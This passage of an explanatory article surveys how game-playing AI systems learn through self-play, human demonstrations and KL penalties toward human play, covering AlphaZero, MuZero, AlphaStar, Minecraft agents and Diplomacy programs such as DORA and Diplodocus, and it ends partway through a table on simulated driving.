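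Stockfish and Elmo were the reigning computer champions in chess and shogi. Both relied on fast search and on evaluation formulas built from human-designed features, such as king safety. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but chose them more carefully. The chess match used only one set of conditions, with a minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for Stockfish's table of positions, and other settings might have changed the margin. The match compared self-play with handcrafted knowledge, not with learning from human examples. More important for this question, the method was not specific to Go. The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, also worked in chess, which has draws, pieces that move in different ways and a board without Go's symmetries.

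### What knowledge remained?

The AlphaZero paper lists the domain knowledge the program used. The two big items are the rules, which the search applies to every imagined move, and inputs and outputs shaped like the board. The other three are more modest:

- The developers used the rules to decide what the network should receive and produce. A chess network gets extra grids for castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. It describes a move by a starting square and one of 73 ways to leave it, such as three squares diagonally or a particular knight's jump.
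- They set the amount of exploration noise according to the typical number of legal moves in each game.
- They ended games that went on too long. Chess and shogi games counted as draws at that point, and Go games went to a scoring rule.

The second item in this list took almost no effort. The first took some effort, but the exact choice mattered little. When the team replaced the structured description of chess and shogi moves with one long list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

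The list excludes human work that isn't knowledge about a particular game. For example, the network design came from image recognition, and AlphaZero's search settings came from AlphaGo Zero, whose developers had tuned them automatically on Go.

Unlike all earlier Go programs, AlphaGo Zero also had no rule against filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Such a rule saves a lot of wasted exploration because filling an eye is usually a terrible move, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn that from the results of its games.

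### MuZero: learning a model of the rules

AlphaZero needs the rules to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed them from the search. Their program, MuZero, learns three functions:

- *representation*, which turns the recent board positions or video frames into a list of numbers called a hidden state
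- *dynamics*, which takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward
- *prediction*, which takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value.

To simulate a move, MuZero applies the dynamics function instead of the rules. During training it follows five real moves from a stored game, and the loss compares its predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with those from the game and the original searches. The hidden state only has to hold whatever helps to predict those three quantities, so it need not resemble a board.

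MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method could not rely on exact rules. In Go, the learned model still worked well when the search ran for 10 seconds per move, 100 times longer than in training. In Atari, searching beyond about 100 simulations did not improve play further, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect the learned model was less accurate there.

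MuZero still needs a real game to provide the legal moves in the current position, the result of the chosen move, and the winner. It works without the rules only when it imagines moves during its search. An engineer with a slow simulator could therefore save simulator runs during the search, but would still need enough real runs to train the model. That number can be large. A version of MuZero designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames for each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play.

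### How do the strongest engines train today?

Current chess and Go engines still rely on self-play data, but many of their networks no longer learn inside AlphaZero's loop.

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that began in 2018, set out to reproduce AlphaZero with games generated on volunteers' computers. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) explains that contributors also used those games to train additional networks by supervised learning, and most of the project's newer networks have been trained this way. One of them, BT4, is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), BT4 playing without search was 270 Elo points stronger than the project's best convolutional network, an older type, with fewer weights and less computation. Better network design had brought this large gain, but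 when developers tried putting BT4 back into the self-play loop, it only regained its previous strength.

Stockfish, which has beaten Leela in most of their championship matches since 2020, now depends on Leela for its training data. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers trained a small, fast evaluation network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions more evaluated by Stockfish. With Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, they removed the last of the handcrafted evaluation formula. They trained Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

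So Stockfish, the leading chess engine, learns by distillation. Leela gained its knowledge through self-play, and supervised learning transfers that knowledge to a network small enough for Stockfish to evaluate hundreds of millions of positions per second. The labels come from machines, but human chess expertise still enters through the inputs people design for the network and their continuing refinements to the search. Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

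In Go, the open-source program KataGo stays closer to AlphaZero. It began with random play, and its developers added training targets and made other improvements so that self-play training needed much less computation. With about 30 GPUs, it reached roughly professional strength in a week. Volunteers are still extending its training, and in September 2026 the project reported that the run was progressing well with new transformer networks. Highly rated programs can still have blind spots, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes one that persists even in a transformer.

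KataGo's developers also used human knowledge to choose positions for the program to practise. They wanted it to study problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classical Japanese collection of very hard Go problems. Ordinary self-play would almost never reach such a position, so they started training games from positions that people had explored in the problem. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo received only the starting positions, without the moves or evaluations people believed were right. This approach could suit fields where experts know which problems matter but not how to solve them.

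### When does pure self-play work?

The AlphaZero loop relies on several properties of board games that are easy to take for granted.

AlphaZero needs a simulator of the game that is exact and very fast. With 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run involved about 1.2 trillion simulations. If each took one second, a single computer would need about 37,000 years. The simulator must be exact because the search favors whatever scores best, so it will favor a bad move if an error in the simulator makes that move look good.

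Each game must end in an unambiguous result, which required some adjustment even in Go. Human players stop when they agree that nothing is left to fight over, and some human scoring rules don't give a clear result if the borders are still unsettled. A beginner that plays at random stops in all kinds of unsettled positions, so Silver and colleagues trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that gives a result for any final position.

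Random play must also reach an end. AlphaGo Zero's first games were nonsense, but each ended within 722 moves and had a winner, so every game produced a useful label from the first day. Where reward is sparse, a search guided by a random network may find no successes for the network to learn from.

Two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, have another advantage. A single value serves both sides, and the opponent can exploit any weakness in the current strategy. A player can in principle find a strategy that guarantees a certain result against every opponent. AlphaZero also needs both players to see the whole board, so games with hidden information, such as poker, require other methods. In games with several players or shared goals, a program that succeeds with copies of itself may not succeed with unfamiliar players.

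Finally, self-play always provides an opponent of matching strength. When two players are equal, each result provides one bit of information, the most a win or loss can provide. If one side wins 99% of the time, the average falls to 0.08 bits, so a beginner and a champion learn little from playing each other. In self-play, the difficulty rises automatically as the learner improves. Designing a bridge or a circuit involves no opponent that improves at the same pace, so somebody has to choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy.

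## Why do some game systems need human examples to get started?

Random play in Go always produces a winner, but in many other tasks an untrained system never succeeds, so reinforcement learning has no successes to learn from. Researchers call this the *exploration problem*. One way to avoid it is to train the system to imitate people first.

### A task with twenty correct choices

The task described earlier takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. An agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of succeeding, so even at a billion attempts per second, it would need about 3,000 years to succeed once.

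If the agent first imitates an expert and picks the right option 90% of the time at each step, it completes the 20-step task with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In a batch of 256 attempts, about 31 succeed.

Reinforcement learning can improve the imitator but not the first agent. A policy gradient changes the weights in proportion to the reward, so a batch of attempts that all earn zero leaves them unchanged. Training on the imitator's 31 successes makes the correct choice more probable at every step. If its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate triples to 36%, and at 99% it reaches 82%.

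Even an agent that imitates humans poorly can be good enough to get started. If it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each step, it will complete a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, and a large training run can include that many.

A designer can also make the task easier by giving a small reward after each correct choice. The agent then needs about ten tries to find the first choice, ten more for the second, and so on, for about 200 in all. But the designer has to know how to recognise progress.

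Self-play helps too, because when two equally weak players meet, one of them often wins. But the result only rewards being a little better than the current opponent, and in a complicated game the players can stop improving.

### How AlphaStar used human games

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and fight, usually for about ten minutes. They can't see most of what their opponent is doing. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and took thousands of actions before a game produced a winner.

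Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* how self-play gets stuck in this game. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will play worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. To find out that a good air strategy would beat its ground strategy, it would have to construct the right buildings in the right order and then fly the units well, over thousands of steps. Random variation is very unlikely to produce all of that at once, and training discourages the failed attempts.

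AlphaStar used human games in three ways:

- Starting weights. For each race, a network learned to predict the players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, or *replays*, by the top 22% of players. The team then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against Elite, a strong opponent built into the game, from 87% to 96%.
- A KL penalty. Throughout reinforcement learning, training penalised the agent for diverging from the imitation policy.
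- Strategy statistics. The team summarised each human game in a statistic called *z*, which lists the first 20 buildings and units and records what else appeared during the game. The main agents often received the z of a random human game, along with extra rewards for following its strategy.

The third method helps with the aircraft problem. If z includes aircraft, the agent earns a reward for building them before it can win with them, and it gets practice flying them in the meantime. In effect, human games supply the small rewards for progress that a designer would otherwise have to invent. In matches against people, AlphaStar received no z and chose its own strategy.

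AlphaStar's main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After 44 days of training, its three agents had ratings between 5,835 and 6,275 on the game's official online service, above 99.8% of ranked players.

### Cycles and the league

Self-play can also get stuck in a cycle. DeepMind's own account of its StarCraft project, *AlphaStar* (2019), uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. An agent that mostly plays rock trains a successor that plays paper, which trains one that plays scissors, which trains one that plays rock again. Each version beats the last, but the agent makes no overall progress. StarCraft has many such cycles because each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others.

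One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the agent plays against all its earlier versions equally often. That wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time. AlphaStar therefore chose harder opponents more often. The probability that agent A would meet an earlier player B was

proportional to (1 − A's win rate against B)^p

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose A beats three opponents 100%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, it never plays the first, plays the second in 24% of games and the third in 76%.

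The team also trained agents whose job was to find weaknesses. The whole group, called the *league*, had three kinds of members:

- *Main agents* tried to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play, 50% on past players chosen by the formula, and 15% on past exploiters and on opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
- *Main exploiters* played only against the main agents and looked for flaws in them.
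- *League exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The team saved frozen copies of the league's members as they trained, and the league grew to almost 900 players. When a main exploiter had beaten the main agents often enough, or had reached its time limit, the team saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation policy. The team sometimes reset league exploiters in the same way. Human play therefore kept influencing the league through the reset exploiters, as well as through the KL penalty and z.

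Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. In smaller test runs, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

### What happened without the human data?

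In another set of test runs, Vinyals and colleagues added the uses of human data one at a time:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitated weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and strategy statistics | 1,540 |

A bot that never acts is rated zero on this scale, and the game's "Very Easy" opponent is rated 418. So the agent without human data was much weaker than an opponent designed for beginners. A 400-point lead on this scale means roughly an 84% chance of winning, a little less than on the usual Elo scale.

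Reinforcement learning gained surprisingly little from the human starting point alone, adding only 84 points to the imitator. Introducing the KL penalty added another 380. DeepMind's account suggests that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on them and abandons the rest before it has learned to play them well. The KL penalty kept those other strategies in use.

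This is one of the clearest tests of human examples in any game, but it was small, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. Each run lasted 10¹⁰ steps, about 5% of the steps a main agent would take in its 44 days of training at the reported speed. With a longer run, the agent without human data might have improved a great deal, or it might have stayed stuck. That agent also got no substitute for the human data, such as a hand-made reward for gathering resources. DeepMind may well be right that a system would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge, but this test can't establish it.

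### How many replays, and how much computing?

AlphaStar's 971,000 replays were probably more than it needed. In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) built a StarCraft agent with the same two stages of training and much less computing power. They trained imitation models on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays, and all three reached a win rate of slightly over 70% against the Elite opponent. However, the model trained on the smallest set showed signs of overfitting, since its performance fell quickly after peaking.

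The quality of the players mattered more than the number of replays. With 17,173 replays from higher-rated players, the win rate peaked at around 85%, about ten points higher than with an ordinary set of similar size. Larger sets helped once the team also increased the number of examples in each training step. After reinforcement learning, SCC beat two top professionals 2–0 each and found strategies that are rare in human games.

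Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, used 288 GPUs to follow AlphaStar's training method as closely as they could for Zerg against Zerg. Their agents kept improving, but the league lost most of its variety within five days. Because they had less computing power for exploration than AlphaStar, they had to supply more human knowledge. They restored the variety by training six additional imitators, each on human games that featured particular units or strategies, and using them as starting points for exploiters. They also wrote rules to guide the agent in a few critical situations. The resulting agent beat two master-level players 5–0 and 4–1, though neither specialised in Zerg.

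### Learning Minecraft from videos

In Minecraft, players dig up materials and craft them into tools, which let them reach better materials. Millions of people have posted videos of themselves playing, but a video doesn't show which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, a project at OpenAI, found a way to fill in the missing actions:

1. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while the team recorded their keys and mouse movements.
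2. A network learned from these recordings to work out the action at each moment of a video. It could look at the frames before and after, which makes the job much easier than predicting what a player will do next. It got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video.
4. A second network learned to imitate the labelled play, using only what a player would have seen up to that moment.

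The machine-generated labels described human behaviour. The agent used the same keyboard and mouse controls as people, at 20 actions per second. Collecting one log this way takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions, even if the agent is already facing a tree. Baker and colleagues put the chance of an agent doing this randomly at 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸.

Imitation got past this obstacle. The network learned to chop down trees and sometimes made a crafting table, which takes a skilled person about 50 seconds. Further imitation of early-game footage got it to stone tools, which take about 2.3 minutes. Reinforcement learning then got it to diamond tools, which take a skilled person over 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. When the team tried reinforcement learning from scratch with the same controls, even collecting logs was nearly impossible, so neither stage would have been enough by itself.

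This from-scratch comparison is more convincing than AlphaStar's in one respect, because at odds of 1 in 10¹⁸, a somewhat longer training run would make no difference. But the odds depend heavily on the controls. A single command for "chop down this tree" would remove most of the difficulty.

### What replaced human examples in other games?

OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by self-play from random weights. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters each try to destroy the other's base, and a game takes the program about 20,000 steps. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although 3,140 of those wins were games its opponents abandoned.

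Human knowledge entered OpenAI Five mainly through the reward. The team used their own experience of the game to choose extra rewards for things like collecting resources, and found these rewards important for successful training. AlphaStar, by comparison, learned from wins and losses plus rewards that came from human games. The OpenAI team also scripted the order in which the agent bought items and learned abilities. They allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and randomised the characters and items in training games so that the agent would meet more situations.

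OpenAI Five also took a lot of computing, training for 180 days over ten months. The team changed the program or the game more than 20 times during that period, transferring the learned weights each time to avoid starting over. They could leave out demonstrations because they had a detailed reward and enough computing power for an enormous amount of practice.

*DeepNash* learned Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, entirely from self-play and without search. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it reached the level of human experts. It repeats three steps:

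1. Choose a reference policy, at first a random one, and change the rewards of the game in a way that depends on it.
2. Shift probability towards actions that do better than average in the changed game, until the policy settles.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference, and start again.

The process approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. DeepNash's reference policy has some of the steadying effect of AlphaStar's KL penalty, but it comes from the agent's own training instead of from people. (In games with human partners, such as Diplomacy, a human reference has a further use.) DeepNash probably also had an easier exploration problem, since each turn in Stratego consists of moving one piece across a board.

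*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. It used the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model of how the game responds to actions. It then practises on sequences that the model generates, so one rare success in the real game can contribute to much more training. But its task was easier than OpenAI's. Crafting an item took a single command, blocks broke faster, and the agent earned a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. Together, the learned model, simpler controls and intermediate rewards took the place of human examples.

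The same line of research later went back to recorded play. The agent Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), obtained diamonds without practising in the real game. It learned a model of Minecraft from recordings and did its reinforcement learning inside that model, using 100 times less data than OpenAI's video agent. Recordings may therefore be valuable to an engineer whose experiments are slow or dangerous, even if trial and error would eventually work.

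### Small mistakes add up

An imitator learns what the expert did in the situations the expert reached. After a mistake, it may reach a situation that no example covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes this as compounding errors.

The machine learning researchers Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad it can get. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the agent is still in familiar situations, and H the number of steps. If the agent recovered at once from every mistake, it would take about εH bad steps on average. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first mistake at step t spoils all the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

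expected bad steps ≤ ε · (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε · H(H + 1) / 2

In the worst case, the number of bad steps grows with the square of the episode's length. An agent that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps takes, on average, about 0.1 bad steps in a 100-step episode if it recovers from its mistakes, and up to 5 if it doesn't. Doubling the episode's length raises the worst case to 20.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no method can avoid the H² growth in every task, even if the learner can act during training and ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches. Many real tasks are easier than the worst case because the learner can correct its mistakes, as a driver who drifts to the left can steer back.

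Reinforcement learning offers another remedy. The agent practises in the situations its own mistakes create and learns from the rewards how to recover. That helps explain why practice improved the Minecraft agent so much. After only imitating videos, it made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44.

Imitation is also less likely to reach the first reward when the task is long. An imitator that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps without error 12% of the time, but 200 steps only about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If all 24,000 actions needed to get a diamond tool had to be exactly right, the imitator would need 99.99% accuracy to keep its 12% success rate. Minecraft is learnable partly because a player can take many wrong actions and still succeed.

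### Does imitation set a ceiling?

The imitation loss rewards an agent for matching its demonstrators, so the agent gains nothing by surpassing them. In practice, imitators often play much worse than the people they copy. AlphaStar's imitation policy had an average rating of 3,699, even after further training on winning games by players rated above 6,200. That was better than 84% of players but about 2,500 points below the players in those games. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 6,050.

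A more lasting problem arises when all the demonstrators lack the same knowledge. Suppose that in the 20-choice task they always get one choice wrong, and the imitator gives the right option a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Its success rate then falls from 12% to about 1 in 74,000. That is still far better than random play, and enough practice would uncover the right option. But a strong KL penalty could make that option hard to adopt, because the agent would be penalized for departing so far from human habits.

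The StarCraft agents, like AlphaGo Master before them, suggest that agents can exceed this ceiling. Despite the penalty, professional players described AlphaStar's style as unusual, and SCC found strategies of its own. These results don't show how much better the agents might have been with a weaker tie to human play.

### Practice with and without a supervised start

Newer game agents usually begin as vision-language models already trained on large collections of images and text. A model like this can recognize a tree and describe what an axe is for, so it starts with much more useful knowledge than AlphaStar's random network. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Player-1* whether such a model still benefits from gameplay demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

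Their demonstrations amounted to only 16.4 hours of play from 172 games. Reinforcement learning then took place in 16 simple games that the team had built for aiming, combat, driving, navigation and menus, with a program keeping score. To see whether the skills carried over, they tested the agents on 100 Minecraft tasks:

| Training | Success before practice | Success after 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
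| Reinforcement learning only | 12.67% | 16.67% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 17.67% | 51.67% |

The demonstrations alone improved success by only five points, but after practice the gap was 35 points. Demonstrations can therefore help much more as a starting point for practice than they do on their own. One possible reason is that the original model could click on things but could not turn a camera with the mouse or hold down several keys. The demonstrations introduced those controls, and practice could then refine them.

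The experiment has some limits. Both agents started from a model that had learned from human data, so neither was learning from scratch. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had also added written reasoning for every action in the human demonstrations, so some of the benefit may have come from Gemini. The run was short, at 100 training steps, and the agent without demonstrations might have caught up later.

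Practice also helped with some tasks more than others. In a larger test with 300 Minecraft tasks, reinforcement learning raised the smaller agent's success rate in combat from 12.5% to 52.3%, but in gathering materials only from 6.6% to 10.4%. Seven of the 16 practice games involved aiming or combat, and none involved gathering materials the way Minecraft requires.

### Do the demonstrations have to be human?

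In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used scripts instead of human players to produce training examples. A language model wrote small games along with scripts that could play them. The scripts read the exact positions of characters and targets from the game's internal state and used standard methods such as pathfinding. The team kept only the successful attempts and trained a vision-language model to imitate them from the screen alone. The resulting agent, Script2Play, was trained without human gameplay or reinforcement learning.

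To compare demonstrations from human players and scripted teachers, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on Minecraft, one on each source. Both copies had the same settings and about 8.7 hours of demonstrations covering the same 429 tasks, and were tested on 136 other tasks. The copy trained on scripted demonstrations led throughout training, by 9.7 to 18.3 percentage points. From the second pass through the data, it also beat a model trained on 40.4 hours of human play, though the larger human set gave better results on tasks that involved menus.

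The scripts' advantage may come more from better-organised examples than from better play. Every scripted attempt had a clear instruction and a confirmed success. The team took the human clips from recordings of people playing Minecraft and had to match them to tasks afterwards. Better-organised human demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

Script2Play still depends on imitation as defined here, because it uses supervised learning with a program as the expert. The language model that wrote the scripts and the vision-language model that learned from them also brought in human knowledge. The method requires a program that can already solve the task when given full information. Such a program is easy enough to write when the task is to walk to a tree and chop it down, but much harder when nobody knows what a good solution looks like.

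## Where does self-play fail against or alongside people?

Human examples can help even an agent that could learn without them. Self-play prepares an agent for opponents and partners like itself. In a two-player zero-sum game that should be enough, because no opponent can exploit a perfect strategy. In games with partners or more than two players, an agent can play very well with copies of itself and still do badly with people.

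### Why two players are a special case

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who knows the plan. Other two-player zero-sum games have safe strategies too. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result when she uses strategy x and her opponent uses y. In a Nash equilibrium (x*, y*), the opponent gains nothing by giving up y*, so no other choice of y can push her result below the equilibrium one:

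u(x*, y) ≥ u(x*, y*) for every y

The right-hand side is called the value of the game, and it is zero if the game is fair. A player who uses x* therefore doesn't lose a fair game on average, whoever the opponent is. But the player may win less than they could with another strategy. The rock-paper-scissors player above only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

It doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, either. Suppose an agent and its opponent have learned their halves of different equilibria. Each half still guarantees its player at least the value of the game, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, both get exactly that.

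This argument fails with three players, even if the points still add up to zero. Suppose each player names one of the others. If two players name each other, they win half a point each and the third loses one. Two players naming each other every time is an equilibrium, and the third then loses every game, whoever they name.

Self-play can also fail when an agent must cooperate with people. Suppose two cars meet on a road, and each driver scores 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria. If an untrained agent happens to keep left 52% of the time and plays with copies of itself, keeping left scores 0.52 on average and keeping right scores 0.48. Training therefore makes the agent keep left more often, which raises the average score for keeping left, until it almost always does so. If it had started out keeping right slightly more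 often than left, it would have settled on right.

An agent that learns to keep left and an agent that learns to keep right both get perfect scores in self-play training. But in a country where people drive on the right, the agent that keeps left collides head-on with oncoming cars. More self-play won't help, because keeping left is the best response to its copies. The agent can only learn the local custom from people, through examples or a written rule.

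### Diplomacy without human games

The board game Diplomacy is a good test because it has two-player and seven-player versions with almost the same rules. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so allies have to anticipate each other. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

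Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, because an action combines orders for all of that player's units. DORA learns by repeating four steps:

1. A network proposes a short list of actions for each player.
2. A search treats the turn as a small game with only those actions and approximates an equilibrium, using a value network to score the positions that would follow.
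3. The program picks a place on the map and randomly changes the orders of the units around it. If a changed action does better against the equilibrium, it joins the list.
4. Training moves the proposal network towards the equilibrium and the value network towards the equilibrium's expected result.

The third step helps DORA find good actions without human examples. In test runs of the two-player game, agents trained with it reached an Elo rating of 1,023, compared with 927 for those trained without it. Agents trained with completely random changes to orders reached only 956, because a small change to a good plan is much more likely to work than a random plan.

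In the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It averaged 78% of the points after a statistical correction for luck.

The seven-player game went differently. Players who share a draw get points in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an older program that learned from human games, and the "human-started" agent trained by DORA's general method but began with networks trained on human games:

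| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's poor result among the SearchBots probably wasn't just a sign of weak play, because SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Stronger evidence comes from two runs of DORA that differed only in their random numbers, each of which did badly among copies of the other. A difference in skill can't explain both results, since the stronger run should have scored above 14.3%. Each run seems to have developed its own customs about whom to support and where, much as two isolated countries might choose to drive on different sides of the road.

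### How strongly should human habits count?

One remedy is the KL penalty from the first section, with a policy that imitates people, π_human, as the reference. If u(a) is the expected result of action a and λ takes the place of β, the agent maximises

E[u] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_human)

AlphaStar used such a penalty mainly to keep useful strategies available during training, whereas here the purpose is to make the agent fit in with people. For fixed values of u, the solution has the same form as before:

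π(a) is proportional to π_human(a) · exp( u(a) / λ )

To see why, call that solution π* and let Z be the sum of π_human(a) · exp(u(a)/λ) over all actions. The objective then equals λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*.

Suppose people keep right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05, but an agent has learned from playing copies of itself that left is worth 1 and right is worth 0. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.05 · e ≈ 0.14 for left and 0.95 for right, so the agent keeps left with probability 0.13. With λ = 0.1, the weight for left grows to 0.05 · e¹⁰ ≈ 1,100, and the agent keeps left with probability 0.999. The agent is equally likely to keep left or right at λ = 1/log 19 ≈ 0.34.

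So a penalty can still fail to preserve the convention. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. It also depends on how useful the human habit is. The formula contains only probabilities and expected results, so it protects a useful convention and a common mistake in the same way.

It helps to apply the penalty to the agent's model of other people as well. If the agent assumes that other drivers keep right 95% of the time, then keeping right is worth 0.95 and keeping left only 0.05. Even with λ = 0.1, the probability of keeping left now falls below 1 in 100,000. The agent can then give its own results a lot of weight and still follow the convention, because following it has the higher expected reward.

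### How did Diplodocus do against people?

The Diplomacy agent Diplodocus works this way. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) keeps most of DORA's training method but changes how it calculates equilibria. During planning, Diplodocus repeatedly draws a λ for each player, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1, because it has no fixed value for how closely that player sticks to human habits. It then chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so human habits barely constrain its search for the best result. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, to make its openings more varied and more like those people play.

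Before the games with people, Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents in a mixed population of Diplomacy programs. The agents below all had the same network architecture:

| Agent | How it used human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not at all | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting weights only | 15% |
| BRBot | Trained against an imitation of people | 18% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting weights, and a fixed human policy to propose moves during training | 20% |
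| Diplodocus-High | Human anchor during training and play | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Human anchor during training and play, with a weaker pull for some players | 29% |

The standard error was about one point. Starting from the human policy added little by itself, and DNVI's moves became less human as training went on. Using the human policy throughout training made a much larger difference, as it did for AlphaStar.

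Bakhtin and colleagues then ran 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. Among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo, a human player second and Diplodocus-Low third. BRBot ranked sixth and DORA 32nd.

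Diplodocus-High averaged 27% of the points, with a standard error of four percentage points. The second-placed human averaged 25%, with a standard error of six, so the ranking doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The results also don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, which averaged 23%, but DORA averaged 13%, nearly three standard errors below Diplodocus-High. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three experts to judge the programs' moves without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest player and as the one they would most like to work with.

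Full Diplomacy also allows private messages, which makes human data even harder to do without. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that agents learning to communicate only with copies of themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Cicero, another Diplomacy program from Meta, combined this kind of human-anchored planning with a language model that negotiated with people in English.

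### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) went beyond toy examples like left and right in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They studied simulated driving with a penalty of this kind and measured how much human data the agent needs.

The nine-second scenes came from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. First, a network learned to imitate the human driver of the recording car in 200 scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. A second network then started from random weights and practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with copies of itself controlling all the other road users. It earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. A KL penalty, weighted by λ = 0.075, discouraged it from departing from the imitator's behaviour.

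The penalty was KL(π_human ‖ π), which reverses the order of the policies in the formula above, so that formula's exact solution doesn't apply. In this order, the penalty equals the behaviour-cloning loss up to a constant, with the imitator supplying the target actions in the situations the learner reaches. The learner therefore did supervised and reinforcement learning at the same time.

The test used 10,000 new scenes. The agent drove one car while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. Cornelisse and colleagues compared it with self-play without the penalty and with SMART, an imitation learner that the team or its developers had trained on different amounts of data:

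| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
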